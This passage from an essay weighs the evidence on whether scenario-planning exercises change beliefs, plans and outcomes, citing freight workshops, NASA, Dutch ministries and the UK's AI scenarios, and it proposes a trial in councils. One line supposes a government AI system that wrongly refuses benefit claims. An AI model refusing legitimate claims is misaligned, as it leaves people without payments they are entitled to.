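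Phadnis and colleagues studied real decisions by running one-day workshops for three American transport bodies that were choosing freight investments, such as highways and rail lines, for the next 30 years. The experts who took part included freight company executives and government planners. In the first two workshops, each expert judged the investments three times: before seeing any scenario, after a session on one randomly assigned scenario, and after hearing how the investments had fared in all the scenarios.

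At the second workshop, held at an ocean port, the experts changed 69% of their individual judgements, but the rises and falls almost cancelled out, and average confidence went from 81.1% to 81.4%. After the session on a single scenario, experts tended to change their judgement of an investment in line with how useful their group had found it in that scenario. Overall, 47% of changes were favourable and 53% unfavourable. When the group had found the investment useful, 63% were favourable, and when it had found the investment wasteful, 69% were unfavourable. Experts who had started out certain changed only 37% of their judgements.

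The workshops had no control group, and people often answer the same question differently the second time, so some of these changes would have happened anyway. The experts had also just discussed the investments with their group, whose votes decided which ones counted as useful, so their colleagues may have influenced them as much as the scenario did. Either way, a department that shows its staff only a take-off scenario should expect them to become more favourable to policies that suit a take-off.

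### Why the results conflict

Schoemaker's and Tetlock's experiments measured different things. If an official thinks AI will settle 20–30% of insurance claims by 2028 and an exercise widens that range to 10–50%, Schoemaker would record a fall in overconfidence. If Tetlock asked the same official for the chance of each outcome, several of the answers might rise and the total might exceed 100%, which would be a logical error. The official is taking more futures seriously in both cases, but only Schoemaker's measure would show an improvement.

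Phadnis and colleagues suggest that familiarity with the topic could explain part of the disagreement between the two student experiments. The MBA students worked on issues they had chosen themselves, and a scenario may have reminded them of things that could go wrong. The undergraduates probably knew little about the future murder rate in Chicago, so a story may have given them a reason to trust what would otherwise have been a guess. The results may also differ because Schoemaker had no control group.

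Of these researchers, only Tetlock checked the forecasts against events. Without that check, nobody can tell whether a change in confidence was an improvement. Wider ranges would help managers whose 90% confidence ranges contain the right answer only half the time, but would make forecasts less useful if the ranges already contain it 90% of the time.

Tetlock's evidence on accuracy is limited, as LeCompte notes. The experts raised their probabilities for events that then didn't happen, but the same exercise would have looked like a success if Canada had broken up. Experts in Tetlock's study also tended to overestimate change before the exercise, so imagining more of it made their forecasts less accurate. Todd found that recent AI forecasters have mostly underestimated change, so the same exercise might have made them more accurate. To judge whether an exercise will improve participants' beliefs,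 an organiser therefore needs to know whether they already overestimate or underestimate change.

### Whether exercises change plans

The third freight workshop gives the most direct evidence on how scenario exercises affect plans. At a federal transport agency, 27 experts chose how to invest in each of 13 types of infrastructure. Their options ranged from committing to specific projects, the least flexible, to setting money aside for that type of infrastructure, the most flexible. The share of choices for the least flexible option fell from 65% before the workshop to 50% afterwards, while the share for the second most flexible option rose from 12% to 23%.

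That is a fairly large shift for one day's work, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The statistical test treated the 351 answers as independent, although they came from only 27 people. The questionnaire also told the experts how flexible each option was, and after a day discussing uncertainty, they might have guessed that they were supposed to prefer flexibility. Flexibility is also not always better. A support scheme that waits for a trigger is more flexible than a full programme, but it does worse if the warning comes too late.

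Workshop recommendations also may not lead to changes in a budget. Wade and colleagues examined the public reports of 24 large Australian companies that use climate scenarios under reporting rules. Only some showed concrete changes in their investments, business models or handling of risk, and many treated the exercise as "box-ticking". Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026) summarise this study and a more hopeful one from NASA in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*.

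In 2005 the new director of NASA's Johnson Space Center asked for a 20-year strategy. A team from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios, including one in which the center connected NASA with commercial and foreign partners. Many leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic. At a retreat in 2006 they rejected the scenarios and wrote their own, in which the center kept its traditional role. But the discussions introduced the idea of the center working as an "integrator", and it later formed alliances with industry and appointed a chief technologist.

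The lead researcher had worked at NASA for more than three decades, so they could follow an influence that an outsider would probably have missed. But the study can't show what would have happened without the scenarios. Commercial spaceflight was growing, and the center might have looked for partners anyway.

Failed scenario exercises are published less often than successful ones, which makes a case in Tasmania useful. *Improving scenario methodology* (Wright, Meadows and colleagues, 2017) describes how researchers there hoped to jolt several organisations into working together on the region's economic and social decline. To save senior people's time, the researchers wrote parts of the scenarios in advance and collected comments separately instead of in long meetings. The exercise achieved less than they had expected.

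The format can also affect whether anyone uses the results. The European Environment Agency describes workshops at the southern Californian water agency where Lempert and Groves used robust decision making. The workshops compared three ways of presenting climate risks. Participants found traditional scenarios the easiest to understand and explain, but said these scenarios gave them less of the information they needed to judge the agency's plans. They found scenarios drawn from the computer search the most useful but the hardest to explain. Planners running an exercise about AI might use a computer search to choose the scenarios, then write each one as an ordinary story.

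### Crises and long-term results

There is very little evidence on whether exercises improve performance in a real crisis. The closest experiment is *Overcoming strategic persistence* (Healey and Hodgkinson, 2024), a laboratory study in which players ran a simulated business over several rounds and had to abandon their old strategy to succeed. Players who had imagined different futures for their industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and so more likely to switch to the winning one. The exercise helped less when the old strategy had been very successful. The managers of a benefits office whose AI has worked well for three years may therefore be the hardest to persuade to change strategy.

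In the simulation, switching strategies was always the right answer. A fair test would also include rounds in which the old strategy still worked, to see whether the exercise made players abandon it too soon.

Shell is still the usual real-world example, though its record in 1973 was mixed. In *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, scenario specialists Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026) write that Shell ignored its early energy scenarios because a small team in London had written them without involving enough top leaders. They write that senior managers had more ownership of later scenarios, which had far more effect even if they were "perhaps less brilliant". If they are right, the effect of an exercise may depend more on senior managers' involvement than on the quality of its scenarios.

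The European Environment Agency's 2009 review of 52 studies found little compelling evidence for the large claims people make about the long-term results of using scenarios. It found no study that later checked whether organisations that used scenarios ended up with more robust strategies, and only one that compared how organisations performed with and without scenarios.

The 2001 study by Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis covered British water companies and IT consultancies. According to the main text of the agency's review, scenario use was associated with higher profits and returns on capital in both industries. But according to the summary of an article by Harries in the review's bibliography, results for the water companies were mixed, and the link in IT was weaker for customer-related measures.

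Even a clear correlation wouldn't show that scenarios raise profits, because successful companies may have more money and time for planning. Suppose 50 of 100 companies are highly profitable, and 60% of those use scenarios, compared with 30% of the other 50. Of the 45 companies that use scenarios, 30 are highly profitable, or 67%. Of the 55 that don't, only 20 are, or 36%. Scenarios would appear to nearly double a company's chance of high profits even if they had no effect.

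Later work has not filled this gap. *Improving scenario methodology* introduced 18 new papers, many of which illustrated a new method with a case study. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* calls such success stories "extremely weak from a scientific standpoint", because they don't show the method's limits or how it works. Chermack and colleagues, who include several of the field's best-known advocates, write of scenario planning's "proven advantages" but also ask for better ways to measure them.

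### What governments do with scenarios

The UK Government Office for Science says that its 2023 AI scenarios are in regular demand and that departments have used them widely, including to stress-test policies. One named example is the Department of Health and Social Care's exercise. But no department appears to have publicly identified a decision that it changed as a result, though some may have done so in confidential advice to ministers. The office could check whether the exercises change decisions by asking each department to record its plans before the exercise and again six months later.

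Officials can use scenarios widely without using them well, as the Netherlands shows. In a 2008 survey of staff at Dutch ministries and related research institutes, nearly all respondents knew about scenarios and more than 90% used them. Dammers, van ’t Klooster and de Wit (2019), in *Using scenarios for environmental, nature and spatial planning policy*, compare this with studies of how officials used one well-known set of scenarios. The housing and planning ministry used the full range in only a few policy processes, and it based important agreements on urban development on a single scenario or forecast.

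*Randstad 2040*, a long-term plan for the cities of the western Netherlands, considered only the two scenarios with high economic growth. The project leader explained that growth was a goal as well as a possibility, and the planners feared that considering low growth would undermine optimism. When the financial crisis came in 2008, nobody knew which planned investments would still be worthwhile in a weak economy.

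Cost-benefit analyses of Dutch motorways had a similar problem. Most presented only one scenario even when analysts had calculated several. They usually chose the one with the highest traffic growth and described it as a middle estimate. Suppose a road costs €500 million and brings benefits of €800 million if traffic grows quickly but €300 million if it grows slowly. A minister who sees only the high-growth scenario will expect a gain of €300 million and won't know that the road could lose €200 million. Dammers and colleagues report that researchers sometimes came under pressure to choose scenarios that favoured a project.

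Officials also copied figures from the scenarios without noticing that the figures depended on current policy continuing. The UK's AI scenarios leave out any policy response by the UK government, so a department could easily make the same mistake by quoting their unemployment levels as a forecast.

Dutch officials had understandable reasons for ignoring part of the range of futures. Many scenario studies offered no practical advice on making policy for several futures at once, and negotiations between many organisations are simpler when everyone works from the same scenario. AI planners will face the same difficulty whenever several departments have to approve a policy. They could let negotiators work from one scenario but require the final agreement to estimate how the policy would perform in the others.

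### Why exercises often lead nowhere

The European Environment Agency identifies the lack of a clear client for scenario exercises as a particular problem in the public sector, where responsibility is divided and departments have competing aims. A labour ministry, for example, might commission an exercise whose main finding is that the finance ministry needs to change the tax system. A company's planners can usually name the executive who will act on their scenarios. Before they begin, organisers should find someone with the authority to change the policy and arrange for that person to attend. They can also copy Shell's rule, described by Dammers and colleagues, that every significant investment proposal must be tested against different scenarios before anyone decides on it.

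Short political horizons are harder to fix. A minister who spends £5 billion on a support scheme in 2027 has to defend the cost that year, while a successor may get the credit in 2030. According to the agency's review, long-term thinking can't solve this by itself. Planners can at least tie the exercise to a decision due this year, such as whether to sign a five-year contract with an AI supplier.

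An exercise can make matters worse if it reveals a threat without a workable response. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations* compares a successful exercise with a failed one and describes three ways people cope with a threat they can't resolve: defending the failing strategy, putting off the decision, or passing it to somebody else. According to the European Environment Agency's summary of this work, scenarios that show the current strategy failing without offering an alternative can trigger these habits again and leave the organisation more stuck.

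A small country's government could easily react like this to a scenario in which foreign companies lose control of superintelligence. Organisers can reduce the risk by interviewing participants beforehand, since the answers can indicate how receptive an organisation will be. They should also end each scenario with at least one step that participants could take, even if it is only deciding which official would call the company.

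### How exercises can do harm

An organisation that has tested a plan against four scenarios may feel safer than it is, because all four might assume that the mobile phone network works or that AI suppliers can be reached. Wade and colleagues found a related problem in Australian companies' climate reports, where assumptions varied so much that a firm could choose favourable futures and still claim to have tested its strategy. AI companies and departments could do the same if a rule required them only to say they had used scenarios.

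Writers can also use a scenario to promote a policy they favour without saying so. They give every other option a fatal flaw and write the story so that the preferred one succeeds. The AI Futures Project announced in advance that its next scenario would be prescriptive and would come with a "policy playbook" defending its recommendations, so readers know to look for weak steps. The Dutch motorway studies were more misleading because they presented a favourable assumption as a neutral estimate. A simple safeguard is to ask an opponent of the policy to write one of the scenarios.

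Stories about an AI race could encourage governments to race. In the earlier model of two countries, when the shared harm from acceleration was high, a country should hold back only if it was more than 80% sure that its rival would too. If vivid scenarios of a racing rival lowered a government's confidence from 85% to 75%, it would accelerate even though the rival had not changed. Tetlock's results make such a drop in confidence plausible, but no published experiment seems to have tested for it with AI scenarios.

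Race scenarios could also make players less willing to race. The race in *AI 2027* ends with the deaths of almost everyone, and the people who ran Intelligence Rising became more open to an agreement with China. Organisers who use a race scenario could pair it with one in which the two sides stop in time, and ask players afterwards what they now believe about the rival government.

Another possible harm is that leaders become so interested in the distant future that they neglect the present. MacKay et al. (2012) describe a single case of this and don't claim that scenario planning caused it. Still, a department whose current AI system wrongly refuses claims should fix that before spending a month discussing superintelligence.

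### How defenders respond

Defenders of the method reply that scenarios are not predictions, so it is unfair to judge them by how they affect people's probability estimates. This is a reasonable defense of an exercise that only looks for gaps in a plan. It doesn't help a ministry dividing a budget, because the ministry needs at least a rough idea of the odds and the exercise may have distorted it.

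Phadnis and colleagues point out that the experts in their study used scenarios once, while companies such as Shell use them continually. Repeated use might well have a larger effect, and it would give people a chance to learn which of their earlier fears were exaggerated. But most government exercises are held only once, so the evidence on single workshops is the most relevant to them.

Others argue that the benefits appear slowly and in unexpected places, as they may have done at NASA. That could be true, but people could also use this argument to excuse almost any failure. Organisers who accept it should say in advance what kind of change would count as a benefit and how many years to wait for it.

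Defenders of scenario exercises can also point to proposals that improved when somebody wrote them out. The plan in *AI 2040*, for example, gained its verification programme that way, and anyone can judge whether that change made sense. However, the same people controlled both the scenario and the plan, and no minister had to give up money or admit a mistake.

The value of a scenario exercise depends mostly on what officials would do without it. Even a flawed exercise could help officials who would otherwise plan for a single future without noticing, but it might be a waste of time if they would otherwise spend the day checking their contracts and testing the backup system. None of these experiments compared scenarios with a well-run alternative of that kind.

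### A study that would measure the effect

Local councils would be good subjects for such a comparison, because Britain has more than 300 of them and many do similar work. Suppose 126 councils that use AI to process claims agree to take part. Researchers randomly assign whole councils, rather than individual staff, to three groups of 42, because colleagues influence one another. The first group spends a day on four contrasting AI scenarios. The second spends a day reviewing its contracts and emergency plans without scenarios. The third carries on as usual and does the scenario exercise a year later.

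They would then measure each of the four effects separately:

- **Beliefs:** before and after the exercise, managers give probabilities for events that will be settled within a year, such as a supplier outage lasting more than a day. The researchers later score these against what happened.
- **Plans:** three months later, reviewers who don't know which group a council was in check its budget and contracts for a funded backup.
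- **Crisis performance:** after six months, each council gets a surprise drill in which its AI system stops. The researchers time how long it takes to process claims by hand. The failure should differ from those in the scenarios, so that nobody does well just by remembering the answer.
- **Outcomes:** over five years, researchers record late payments, wrongful refusals and the cost of preparations that nobody needed.

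Some of the drills should be false alarms. Researchers should also publish their measures in advance, so that they can't later choose whichever one improved.

If 40% of councils would have a working backup without the exercise and 70% would with it, a study with 42 councils in each group would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the exercise raised the figure only to 50%, each group would need nearly 390 councils for the same chance, more than there are in Britain. A study with groups of 42 could detect a large effect on plans but would probably miss a modest one. Differences in rare disasters would be even harder to detect.

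A country has only one finance ministry, so researchers can't run the same trial on national policy. They could instead randomly assign half of its officials to write recommendations before the exercise and half to write them afterwards, without the two groups talking to each other in between. Reviewers could then compare the recommendations without knowing which were written before the exercise. This would measure only what officials advise, but it would take only a few days and could be added to an exercise the ministry was already planning.
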